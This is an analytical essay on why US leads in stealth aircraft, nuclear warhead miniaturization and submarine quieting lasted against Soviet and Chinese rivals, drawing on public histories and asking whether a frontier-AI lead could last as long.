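# Why American leads in stealth aircraft, nuclear weapons design and submarine quieting lasted, and whether a lead in AI could

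## How stealth, nuclear weapons and quiet submarines work, and what needs explaining

During the Cold War the United States gained a lead over the Soviet Union in three military technologies and kept it for years or decades. Its aircraft were harder for radar to detect, its nuclear warheads produced more explosive energy for their weight, and its submarines were quieter. Historians and defence analysts disagree about why these leads lasted. People are asking again because American companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and nobody knows how long they will keep that lead.

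### The physics

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. Engineers express the strength of an aircraft's echo as its radar cross-section, an area in square metres. The wave weakens as it spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo falls off with the fourth power of the distance. As a result, halving the cross-section shortens the range at which a given radar can detect the aircraft by only about 16 percent. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to cut the range of Soviet radars by a factor of ten. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, by the historian Westwick (2021), explains that this meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of ten thousand. Coatings that absorb radar waves helped, but shape mattered more. A tilted surface, like a tilted mirror, reflects most of the wave away from the radar. Some of the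 remaining echo comes from weaker waves scattered by edges, and designers needed both a good theory and a computer to predict these for a whole aircraft. They also needed computers in the cockpit, because a shape that suits radar often flies badly and a human pilot cannot correct it fast enough.

The first atomic bombs got their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium nuclei. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to create the conditions in which isotopes of hydrogen fuse, and fusion releases far more energy for the same mass, according to the K1 Project's *Nuclear Weapons 101*. The earliest hydrogen bombs were enormously heavy, and shrinking them took years more work. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, measures this progress by the yield-to-weight ratio, a weapon's explosive energy divided by its mass. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb,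 yielded about 20 kilotons (the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT) and weighed 4,700 kg. The W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, yields 100 kilotons and weighs 164 kg, a ratio more than a hundred times better. Very large bombs score well on this measure almost automatically. At its maximum yield of 100 megatons, the 27-tonne Soviet "Tsar Bomba" has a higher ratio than the W76, but the US Atomic Energy Commission judged that its designers had merely scaled up an ordinary hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein sees the real skill in weapons that yield between 100 kilotons and a megaton and weigh less than a tonne. Every American weapon of that kind dates from after 1962.

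Passive sonar finds a submarine by listening for its noise rather than sending out a pulse, and it works when that noise stands out from the noise of the sea and of the listener's own ship. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines, divides a submarine's radiated noise into two parts. Pumps, generators and gears turn at steady rates and produce tones at particular frequencies. Water rushing over the hull and bubbles around the propeller produce a continuous spread of sound that resembles the background noise of the sea. Low frequencies travel farthest, so a sonar with filters for a few low tones can pick out a submarine well beyond the distance at which its general noise fades into the background. Only a large array can tell where low-frequency sound comes from, because the wavelengths are long. In a 1952 exercise off Bermuda, the American submarine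 K-1 used a big bow array to hear another submarine running its diesel engine 30 miles away. K-1's captain was used to ranges of a few miles at most.

Nuclear power at first made the noise problem worse. A diesel submarine could shut off its engine and creep along on batteries, whereas the coolant pumps of an early reactor ran whenever the reactor supplied power. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, could outrun its hunters but was loud all the time. The propeller adds its own noise through cavitation. Where the blades move fast enough, the water pressure drops until the water turns to vapour, and the bubbles collapse with small shock waves that sonar can detect. Monroe Jones, a former submariner writing in *The Submarine Review*, also describes the low note made by the beat of the blades. Five blades turning at 300 revolutions a minute pass a given point 25 times a second. At moderate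 to high speeds the propeller makes more noise than any other source, according to a paper in the *Twenty-First Symposium on Naval Hydrodynamics* (1997).

American engineers reduced both kinds of noise. On USS Thresher, which entered service in the early 1960s, they mounted the engine plant on a flexible raft inside the hull, so that less vibration reached the water. Later propellers had up to seven curved blades and could drive the submarine while turning more slowly. The raft made Thresher larger, costlier and a few knots slower than its predecessor. The navy accepted these drawbacks because quieting made the submarine harder to detect and improved its own sonar's ability to pick up other vessels. A submarine has what navies call an acoustic advantage when it can hear its opponent at a greater range than the opponent can hear it.

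### The puzzle

Little of the underlying science belonged to the United States alone. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, developed a central piece of the theory behind stealth aircraft, which filled the gaps in American calculations of radar scattering. He published it openly in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962), and a US Air Force programme for translating Soviet technical literature brought it to American aircraft designers. Northrop, which later built the B-2 bomber, made particular use of it.

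The nuclear case is similar. Scientists in many countries saw in 1939 that a fission weapon was possible. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the physics has been in textbooks for most of a century and that only nine states have ever built a bomb. The Soviet Union had built one by 1949, so the lasting American lead was in the quality of the weapons. As for submarines, American researchers published a description in 1948 of the deep layer of ocean that carries low-frequency sound over thousands of miles. The Soviet navy, like the American and British navies, took possession of Germany's most advanced submarines at the end of the Second World War and could study them.

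So the leads need an explanation beyond who understood the physics. A durable lead is an advantage in a fielded capability that lasts for years because rivals neither match it nor cancel its effect. "Fielded" means in regular military service, which excludes prototypes and theories such as Ufimtsev's.

Such a lead can end in three ways. One is parity, where a rival copies the technology until its own systems perform about as well. The US lost its lead in putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile this way. In 1971 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, described this technology as the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons, and officials assumed that nobody would match American miniaturization for a generation. Soviet engineers soon had multiple warheads of their own, and their heavier missiles could carry more of them. *On Optimism About New Military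 Technologies* uses the episode to illustrate the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a permanent advantage.

A rival may instead find a countermeasure, which is a sensor, weapon or tactic that makes the advantage less useful without reproducing it. By 1943 Allied aircraft with radar could catch German submarines when they had to surface to run their diesel engines. Germany responded with the snorkel, a pipe that supplied air to the engines while the hull stayed underwater, leaving a much smaller target for radar. This did not depend on better German radar. Countermeasures tend to be countered in turn, and by 1950 a new American airborne radar had recovered much of the lost detection range.

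The remaining possibility is that warfare changes and the advantage matters less. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* gives the example of the Royal Navy, which was the world's best at using battleships. It invented the aircraft carrier but at first saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships. Japan and the United States used carriers as floating airfields and transformed naval warfare without having to build a better battleship.

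### Proposed explanations

Six explanations recur for why rivals took so long to bring any of this about.

- Secrecy kept them from learning enough to copy the weapons or to counter them.
- The US government was the only buyer, or the buyer whose permission every other sale needed, so no commercial market spread the technology abroad.
- Rivals lacked the specialized yards, plants, suppliers and machines that turn a design into hardware.
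- Much of what the builders knew was tacit knowledge, which a spy cannot photograph.
- In the nuclear case, American designers hold results from explosive tests that a latecomer cannot gather without testing weapons itself.
- Rivals could have matched the United States and decided to spend their money on something else.

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they have different implications. If secrecy preserved a lead, a serious leak should shorten it. If industry or skill preserved it, a rival could have the full drawings and still fail. If the rival preferred other weapons, it should catch up fairly quickly once it changes its mind, without great technical difficulty.

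Tacit knowledge, the least familiar item on the list, is the skill and judgment of people and teams that documents do not fully convey. A bread recipe gives the weight of the flour and the heat of the oven, but a baker tells by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough, and most people learn this through practice, preferably beside someone who already knows. Westwick reports that Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design shop, the Skunk Works, claimed the Soviets could not have reproduced the SR-71 spy plane even with its blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld the titanium. Johnson was not a neutral judge of his own product. His example also combines two of the explanations above, since a factory may fail to work titanium because its welders lack skill or because it lacks the right machines. The factory can sometimes buy the machines, but its welders need years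 to gain experience.

### Why people compare AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Making one takes chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Developers gather a vast quantity of text, computer code and other material, and run a training algorithm on thousands of specialized chips. The algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the material well. Further training then makes the model useful. Researchers and engineers decide what to try and keep the systems running. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, though using it widely takes a great many chips. Someone who steals the weights therefore has the finished product, unlike in the military cases, where a thief with the blueprints of a submarine would still have to build it.

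People compare AI with Cold War weapons partly because so much is at stake. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly liken the arrival of AI that surpasses humans in every field to the birth of nuclear weapons, though it calls the parallel imperfect. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one reason why the size of a lead could matter so much. Nuclear peace has depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to disarm its rival first. If so, a ten-year lead would have very different consequences from a lead of a few months, both for the state that holds it and for everyone else.

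Whether AI can support a long lead is in dispute. Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute argues that rivals now reproduce AI advances within months or even weeks, because laboratories publish their methods, researchers move between countries and the chips are commercial goods. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, written when a Go-playing program was still the state of the art, argues that costly, complex technologies with only military uses, such as stealth, spread slowly, while technologies that businesses want spread fast, as railways did in the nineteenth century. It places AI much closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. But it also says that an early leader could stay ahead for much longer if the most important military uses of AI come out of closed defence research, or if computing becomes so expensive that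 only the richest companies and states can afford it.

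## Monopoly and qualitative lead: nuclear weapons after 1945

The United States had two kinds of lead in nuclear weapons after 1945. The first was a monopoly, meaning that no other state had the weapons, and it lasted four years, until 1949. The second was a qualitative lead, meaning that the United States had better versions of weapons its rivals also had. Most of the American advantage came after 1949, and the clearest part of the qualitative lead dates only from the early 1960s. That part covered only some classes of warhead. No single lead spanned the whole Cold War, and the Soviet Union was level or ahead in some classes of weapon.

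### A shorter monopoly than expected

The monopoly began with the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. American intelligence had expected it to last about twice as long. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the agency's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated both on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer but still more than a year late. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the CIA office repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper produced after the test, three days before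 President Truman announced that the Soviet test had taken place.

Much of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and analysts trusted them over evidence to the contrary. In January 1947, reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, described shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only a nuclear programme would need that much calcium of such purity, to help separate uranium metal from ore. The shipments were enough for Soviet plants to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The office decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size, so the project must be going badly.

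Analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project, although Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and knew that a bomb could work. Dennis notes in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013) that the Soviet project still took slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry.

### The design lead, step by step

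The United States and the Soviet Union began serious work on the hydrogen bomb at almost the same time. Truman ordered American work to continue in January 1950, and the Soviet committee responsible for nuclear weapons discussed a Soviet one within four days, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996). The United States exploded a hydrogen device, code-named Mike, in November 1952. Nine months later, on 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion.

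Which country was ahead that summer depends partly on definition. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied the radioactive debris and decided that the Soviet bomb was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion supplied no more than 20 percent of its power. But it was a usable weapon that an aircraft could carry, which Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* counts as its key advantage over the far more powerful Mike. A Soviet bomber dropped a true hydrogen bomb, of 1.6 megatons, on 22 November 1955.

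China tested its first atomic bomb much later, on 16 October 1964, but took only about three years to test a hydrogen bomb, in 1967. The same step had taken the United States seven years and the Soviet Union six. Chinese scientists made this step without foreign help, according to Hui Zhang's history in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

Miniaturization gave the United States its clearest advantage. The CIA's *DCI Briefing to Joint Chiefs of Staff* (July 1963) compared what each side could build without further tests. The yields given here are calculated from the yield-to-weight ratios in its chart. In a warhead of about 270 kg, the United States could get 1.2 megatons and the Soviet Union 0.39. At 900 kg the figures were 5 and 2.6 megatons. At 2,700 kg the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, with 13.8 megatons against 12, and at 11 tonnes it could build a 100-megaton weapon for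 which the chart shows no American counterpart.

The same chart shows that before the tests of 1961 and 1962, the two sides' 900 kg weapons had nearly equal yields, at 2 and 1.8 megatons. The gap in that weight class therefore opened about thirteen years after the monopoly ended.

These figures were estimates. American analysts inferred Soviet designs from debris and from the shock of the explosions, and they put the error on large yields at 20 to 30 percent. The people who quoted such figures were also arguing over a treaty to ban most nuclear tests. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, supported it and told the Senate that American weapons of small and intermediate size were clearly superior. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), opposing an earlier proposal for a ban, stressed a "substantial" Soviet lead at very high yields and American uncertainty about small Soviet weapons. Time's *Defense*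 reported that year that McNamara also conceded the Soviet lead in the tens of megatons, so the two camps agreed about the very large weapons.

The CIA thought that Soviet designers, given years of unlimited underground testing, would overcome the American advantage in light warheads, and that both countries would eventually approach the same physical limits. According to Wellerstein, France apparently reached the American range by the 1970s with some American help. China tested five times between 1982 and 1984 to develop a neutron bomb (which kills mainly by radiation) and smaller warheads. A 2015 history from NDU Press treats the test of 19 December 1984 as the breakthrough.

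Analysts disagree about how far China then got. In 2002 a CIA official told a senator that China would probably need more tests to make a warhead small enough for several to fit on a mobile missile. *Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (Zhang, 2025) draws on new Chinese-language sources and concludes that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than most analysts have thought.

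Light warheads also made it easier to fit one missile with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). *MIRV* (Buchonnet, 1976), a history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the idea to 1962, its authorization to 1965 and the first operational missile, Minuteman III, to June 1970. Minuteman was small because its designers had fixed its dimensions in the late 1950s, when solid-fuel engines of that size were the best available. McNamara's Pentagon also limited the number of missiles. That left the payload as the main thing to improve, just as the list of Soviet targets was growing and the United States expected Soviet missile defences.

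By February 1976 the Soviet Union was deploying MIRVs on three new missiles, less than six years behind the United States. Its warheads may still have been heavier than American ones of the same yield, because a large rocket can carry several heavy warheads. According to American figures from 1962, the Soviet SS-7 had a payload of about 1,400 to 1,600 kg, against 250 to 340 kg for Minuteman.

China also began with a large missile. *Pentagon Report* (Kristensen, 2015) describes the first public American statement that China had fielded MIRVs, on its silo-based DF-5. About fifteen years earlier, the CIA judged that China had had the technical ability to do so for twenty years. China thus fielded MIRVs some 45 years after the United States, though it was perhaps only ten years behind in technical ability. Its choice of a small arsenal explains part of the delay between ability and deployment.

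| Step | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 (4 years later) | October 1964 (19 years later) |
| First test of a true hydrogen bomb or device | November 1952 | November 1955 (3 years later) | 1967 (about 15 years later) |
| Tests that opened the way to light thermonuclear warheads | 1962 | None below 270 kg detected by July 1963 | December 1984 (22 years later) |
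| MIRVs in service | June 1970 | By February 1976 (under 6 years later) | Reported in 2015 (about 45 years later) |

The table leaves out safety and reliability because there are no firm public dates for the Soviet and Chinese equivalents. Comparing only each country's best warhead would also miss the older, less safe weapons still in its stockpile, as the American record shows. *US Nuclear Stockpile*, a chapter of the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, describes the W33, an artillery shell from 1956, as so unsafe that the services kept its nuclear material apart from the shell. The W80 cruise-missile warhead of 1981 weighed about the same, had more than twenty times the yield and could safely be kept fully assembled on its missile. Yet in 1983 the United States still had about 1,800 W33s and some 1,200 B28 bombs, a type from 1958, and was planning to refit some of the B28s with explosive less likely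 to detonate in a fire or crash.

### What the yield-to-weight ratio measures

Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, weighed 4,400 kg and yielded about 15 kilotons, or 0.0034 kilotons per kilogram. The W76 missile warhead weighs 164 kg and yields 100 kilotons, or 0.61 kilotons per kilogram, about 180 times as much. Weights of modern warheads are uncertain, and a comment on Wellerstein's article cites Soviet intelligence data that put the W76 at only 91.7 kg, which would make the improvement about 320-fold.

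Part of the gain came from fissioning a larger share of the fuel. Less than a kilogram of Little Boy's 64 kg of uranium fissioned. Fusion fuel also contributed, because it releases nearly three times as much energy per kilogram as uranium.

Designers cared about the ratio of yield to weight because a missile can carry only so much weight to a given range. Little Boy weighed thirteen times the Minuteman's 340 kg payload, while the weight of two W76 warheads would have been within it. A lighter warhead lets a missile fly farther or carry decoys and extra warheads. It also lets the missile be small enough to fit inside a submarine.

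Extra yield, by contrast, brings diminishing returns. The distance at which an explosion destroys a given target grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. The CIA's 1963 briefing estimated that 1.2 megatons would severely damage a Minuteman silo from 0.43 miles away and 100 megatons from 1.9 miles. That is about 83 times the yield for 4.4 times the distance, close to what the cube root predicts.

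Improving accuracy is therefore more effective against a silo than increasing yield. Time reported that Pentagon planners assumed a 20 percent gain in accuracy was worth a doubling of yield. The cube-root rule supports this, because doubling the yield widens the destructive radius by 26 percent, and a missile that lands about a fifth closer to its target does equally well. The same rule favours several small warheads over one large one. In the 1962 figures, Minuteman's 340 kg payload could be a single 1.5-megaton warhead or three of 250 kilotons each. The three warheads have half the total yield but would still devastate about 90 percent as much area, which could be divided among three different places.

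The ratio is still not a good measure of deterrence. A retaliatory force deters an attack if enough of it would survive a first strike and reach its targets, which depends on silos, submarines, communications and numbers. McNamara told the Senate that very high-yield warheads made relatively poor retaliatory weapons because they needed huge missiles, which were hard to protect, hide or move. At its peak, the Soviet arsenal held tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands ready for use at short notice, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Having lighter warheads did not protect American cities against a force of that size.

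### Whether a better warhead was any use

If each side could destroy the other, the American lead in nuclear weapons design may have given the United States no advantage it could use. American behaviour supports this view. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that in the 1950s a large advantage in deliverable nuclear forces made American threats more credible. That advantage outlasted the monopoly and depended on numbers, bombers and bases as well as design. As the Soviet arsenal grew in the 1960s, the threats lost credibility, and American planners turned to precision weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. They would have had less reason to do this if superior warheads had still given them leverage.

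The opposing case rests on destroying missiles before they can be launched. Small warheads on accurate missiles can destroy hardened silos, and putting several warheads on each missile (MIRVs) lets an attacker do this with fewer missiles. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying each one. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses all 100 missiles to destroy 50. With three per missile, it can attack every silo with 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve. Buchonnet lists a stronger first-strike capability among the advantages of MIRVs, although their declared purpose was deterrence. Senior officials took warhead design seriously for similar reasons. In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense* (1963), CIA director John McCone warned that Soviet silos were becoming less vulnerable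 to America's comparatively low-yield warheads. He noted that designs from the latest tests could multiply those yields by three to five at the same weight, and he feared that a test ban would leave the United States at a disadvantage.

The arithmetic assumes that the missiles work and land where they should, that one explosion does not wreck the next incoming warhead, and that the victim does not launch while the attack is still on its way. Leitenberg (2026) treats all of these conditions as constraints on American counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. The arithmetic also leaves out submarines at sea.

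In the 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union, with its heavy missiles, had acquired such a first-strike capability. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) used Soviet archives to show that it had not, and that American estimates had greatly exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The supposed Soviet lead still influenced policy, because fear of it added to the American sense of vulnerability that helped to end détente.

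The evidence better supports a more modest benefit of the American lead. Light warheads let the United States put a retaliatory force on small missiles in submarines and silos, and MIRVs let that force overwhelm missile defences for less than the defences would cost. The Soviet Union built its retaliatory force with larger rockets. Its designers may have stayed behind in light warheads for years, but by then the Soviet arsenal had removed most of the political value of the American lead.

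## Being first and being matched: how long the stealth lead lasted

The American monopoly in stealth aircraft lasted about 33 years, compared with four for nuclear weapons. It began in October 1983, when the US Air Force's F-117 attack aircraft became operational, and ended in late 2016, when China's J-20 fighter entered service. Since then the American lead over China in stealth fighters has been in quality, and outsiders can judge its size only roughly. No other country has shown a stealth bomber, so the American monopoly in those continues.

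These figures depend on what counts as having a stealth aircraft. A country may have flown only a demonstrator, an experimental aircraft that proves the idea works. It may have stealth aircraft in service or, later, enough of them to matter in a war. It reaches parity only when those aircraft also perform about as well as the other side's.

| Aircraft | First flight of demonstrator or prototype | Entry into service | Numbers |
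|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 (US) | December 1977 (Have Blue) | October 1983 | 59 by July 1990 |
| B-2 bomber (US) | July 1989 | 1997 (first delivery 1993) | 21 in all |
| F-22 (US) | September 1990 (YF-22) | December 2005 | 187 by May 2012 |
| F-35 (US) | October 2000 (X-35) | July 2015 | Over 1,000 by the end of 2024, including allies' aircraft |
| Su-57 (Russia) | January 2010 | December 2020 | Still small |
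| J-20 (China) | January 2011 | Late 2016 or 2017 | About 50 by the end of 2019, perhaps 500 by mid-2026 |
| J-35 (China) | October 2012 (FC-31) | In early production in late 2025 | Still small |

Writers who use different milestones can date the same aircraft years apart. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, published in The Diplomat, Andrea and Mauro Gilli put the F-117's entry into service in 1987 and the B-2's in 1989. But the first F-117 unit was ready for combat in 1983, and the B-2 made its first flight in 1989. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, dates the J-20 to late 2016, while other writers date it to 2017.

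### The length of the lead

China was 33 years behind the first American stealth aircraft at both first flight and entry into service. Russia was 32 years behind at first flight and 37 at entry into service. But the F-117 was a slow attack aircraft without a radar, and China's J-20 is a large supersonic fighter whose nearest American counterpart is the F-22. China was 20 years behind the F-22 at first flight and only 11 at entry into service. The gap narrowed because the Americans took 15 years to get the F-22 from demonstrator to operational squadron, and the Chinese took less than six with the J-20.

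There is no agreed threshold for how many stealth aircraft make a useful fleet. If 50 is enough, the F-117 fleet had passed it by 1990 and the J-20 fleet reached it around the end of 2019, a lag of about 30 years. China matched the size of the whole F-22 fleet between late 2022, when serial numbers suggested 200 J-20s, and May 2024, when the defence publisher Janes counted about 195. By that measure China was ten to twelve years behind. Aircraft counts can also overstate how far an air force has converted to a new type. Janes' *China inducts additional J-20 stealth fighters* reports that 12 Chinese air brigades had J-20s by May 2024, but only three were fully equipped with them.

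China's J-20 production rose from about 20 a year in 2020 to about 120 a year by late 2025, according to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London. FlightGlobal reports a lower estimate, based on satellite images, of up to 100 a year.

The estimate of 500 J-20s by mid-2026 comes from Andreas Rupprecht, a longtime observer of Chinese military aviation whom Newdick quotes. It is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300 that RUSI counted in service a year earlier, since adding 120 over the year would bring the total to only about 420. But RUSI expected the number built to be higher than the number in service, so the two estimates may be close. Both are well above the 185 F-22s the US Air Force still has, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. But the United States also has several hundred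 F-35s, so China has not overtaken the American stealth fighter force as a whole.

### China's newer aircraft

The J-35 is smaller than the J-20 and has carrier and land-based versions. In 2020, Bronk's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* still described its forerunner, the FC-31, as potentially a development programme. By late 2025 he judged the J-35 was almost certainly in low-rate production. The carrier version has taken off by catapult from the Fujian during the ship's sea trials (Balestrieri 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters and the US Built*). The land-based version went on static display for the first time at the Zhuhai air show, with its manufacturer's badge on the tail instead of the air force's. Observers took the badge as a possible sign that the jet is for export, according to *China's J-35A stealth fighter arrives in Zhuhai for first-ever static display*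 (Sun 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Two larger steps, the J-36 and the J-50 (also called the J-XDS), are still at the prototype stage. Both are tailless and appeared in late 2024. The J-36 is very large and has three engines, while the J-50 is about the size of an F-22. *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights Into* (Trevithick, 2026) found that the J-36's design was still changing in September 2026. The planned American counterpart, the F-47, grew out of experimental aircraft that flew in secret, so public first-flight dates are a poor guide to which country is ahead.

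China has gone further with drones. In November 2026 it released footage of the GJ-11, a stealthy flying-wing combat drone, carrying out a live-fire strike and flying alongside J-20s, according to *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026).

There is still no sign of the H-20, China's planned stealth bomber. In an interview with Altman (2026), *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up According To Ex Air Force Secretary*, Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary from 2021 to January 2025, could not say when it would appear. China is testing two very large stealthy flying wings, one of them as big as a B-2, but Kendall did not know what they were for. He suggested reconnaissance, perhaps with some ability to strike. If neither is a bomber, the American lead in stealth bombers has lasted 37 years so far, counting from the B-2's first flight.

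### Radar range and the cost of small flaws

Judging whether the newer aircraft are equal to American ones requires a closer look at how cross-section affects detection. Suppose a radar transmits power P through an antenna that concentrates it by a factor G. At a distance R, the power crossing each square metre is PG/(4πR²). A target with cross-section σ returns as much as if it had caught σ square metres of that beam and scattered it equally in all directions. The echo then spreads over another sphere of area 4πR², and a receiving antenna of effective area A collects

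received power = PGAσ / ((4π)²R⁴)

The radar detects the target as long as this exceeds some minimum, P_min. The greatest detection range is therefore

R_max = [PGAσ / ((4π)²P_min)]^(1/4)

For a given radar everything here is fixed except σ, so the range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section.

A radar that can detect an aircraft with a radar cross-section of 10 square metres from 400 km away would detect one of 1 square metre at 225 km, 0.1 at 126 km, 0.01 at 71 km and 0.001 at 40 km. The last figure is the tenfold cut in range that the Pentagon wanted in 1974, and it reduces the area the radar covers by a factor of a hundred. A chain of radars whose coverage used to overlap then has gaps that aircraft can fly through.

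The fourth root helps an imitator because each tenfold cut in radar cross-section takes less off the detection range than the one before. In this example, the first cut takes off 175 km and the fourth only 31 km. A rival that manages a thousandfold cut, ten times less than the American standard, still gets most of the reduction in range. Its aircraft would be visible from 71 km instead of 40. The importance of those 31 km depends on the task, but they may decide whether a bomber can slip between two radars or release its weapon before the defenders see it.

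Small flaws matter most on aircraft with very small radar cross-sections. Radar waves make electric currents flow across an aircraft's skin, and where the currents meet a gap, a step or a raised screw head, they send some of the energy back towards the radar. On average, the echoes from different parts of the aircraft add up. If a badly fitting panel adds 0.01 square metres to a cross-section of 10 square metres, the radar detects the aircraft only about 100 metres farther away. On an aircraft with a cross-section of 0.001 square metres, the same panel multiplies the total by eleven and increases the detection range from 40 km to 73 km.

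This is why Gilli and Gilli, in The Diplomat, regard the last step towards perfect manufacture as both the most important and the most expensive. They say a couple of loosely tightened fasteners are enough to compromise a stealthy jet. A country can have the right theory and the right shape and still lose much of the benefit through poorly made joints. A chip in the coating or a poorly sealed edge also adds a radar echo.

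### How close the J-20 and Su-57 come

Governments keep measured radar cross-sections secret, and the public figures are weak evidence. National Security Journal has reported a claim that the J-20's cross-section is a hundred times the F-22's. If that were true, a given radar would detect the J-20 from about 3.2 times as far away. But a single number is almost meaningless without the angle and the radar frequency, because the same aircraft can return a tiny echo from the nose and a large one from the side. An analyst working from photographs can model the shape but not the joints, the internal structure or the coating. China closely guards the composition and performance of its coatings (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). In peacetime, stealth aircraft often carry reflectors that keep foreign radars from measuring their true cross-sections.

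The remaining evidence is the judgment of people who may have seen better data. Kendall told Altman in December 2026 that Chinese stealth had improved but was still less sophisticated than American stealth. He thought the United States was probably also ahead in sensors and in combining aircraft systems, but said he had seen no intelligence since leaving office about two years earlier. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who then commanded US air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but added that the Air Force had had little chance to assess it. The aircraft has changed since then, and RUSI calls the J-20s of 2020 relatively immature and the upgraded J-20A technologically mature. That assessment covers the whole aircraft and does not measure its stealth.

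*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) makes the earlier case for a wide gap, arguing that modern weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than weapons were a century ago. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli thought the J-20 might equal or beat the F-117 in some respects, such as manoeuvrability, but fell short of it in others, and they did not consider it equal to the F-22. China had only a few dozen J-20s then, and their assessment gave heavy weight to the jet's weak engines. The J-20 has since received Chinese engines and better electronics, so their assessment of the aircraft is now more dated than their argument about complexity.

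*The Myth of Russia and China's Peer Stealth Threat* (2025), an opinion article in Asia Times, is more sceptical. It calls the stealth of both countries' aircraft unproven and says that Russia has no verified stealth aircraft to test its own systems against. The article is right to warn against taking Russian and Chinese descriptions on trust, but it does not show that the aircraft are poor, because a country can measure its own designs on a test range and keep the results secret.

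Less is public about the Su-57. RUSI describes its deliveries during the war in Ukraine as modest. Russia has not sent crewed aircraft deep into Ukrainian airspace at any serious scale since March 2022, so outsiders have had little chance to see how well the jet evades hostile radar. Russia has passed the first two milestones with the Su-57, but too few have been delivered, and too little is publicly known about their performance, to call it an equivalent of the F-22.

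China could also make up for a gap in quality with numbers. *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military* (Kazianis, 2026) applies an equation from 1916 in which fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to quality. A side outnumbered three to one would need aircraft nine times as good to be equal. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted in 2025 that by 2027 China would outnumber American forces west of the international date line by five to three in the newest generation of fighters. By the same rule, the American aircraft would need to be about 2.8 times as good. But the rule assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every opponent, which stealth is meant to prevent, so it is more useful as a warning about small fleets than as a forecast.

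### Aircraft that are stealthy only from the front

Analysts often describe the J-20 and Su-57 as stealthiest from the front. Suppose a fighter has a cross-section of 0.01 square metres from ahead and 1 square metre from the side and rear. The radar in the earlier example would detect it at 71 km as it approached and at 225 km once it turned away. A fighter defending its own coast can keep its nose towards the enemy for much of an engagement, fire a long-range missile and then retreat under cover of its own air defences. Kendall stressed China's interest in long-range missiles that threaten the tankers American fighters depend on. For attacking tankers this way, stealth from the front may be nearly as good as stealth all round. A bomber crossing a defended country passes radars on every side, so a design that is stealthy mainly from the front would fail there.

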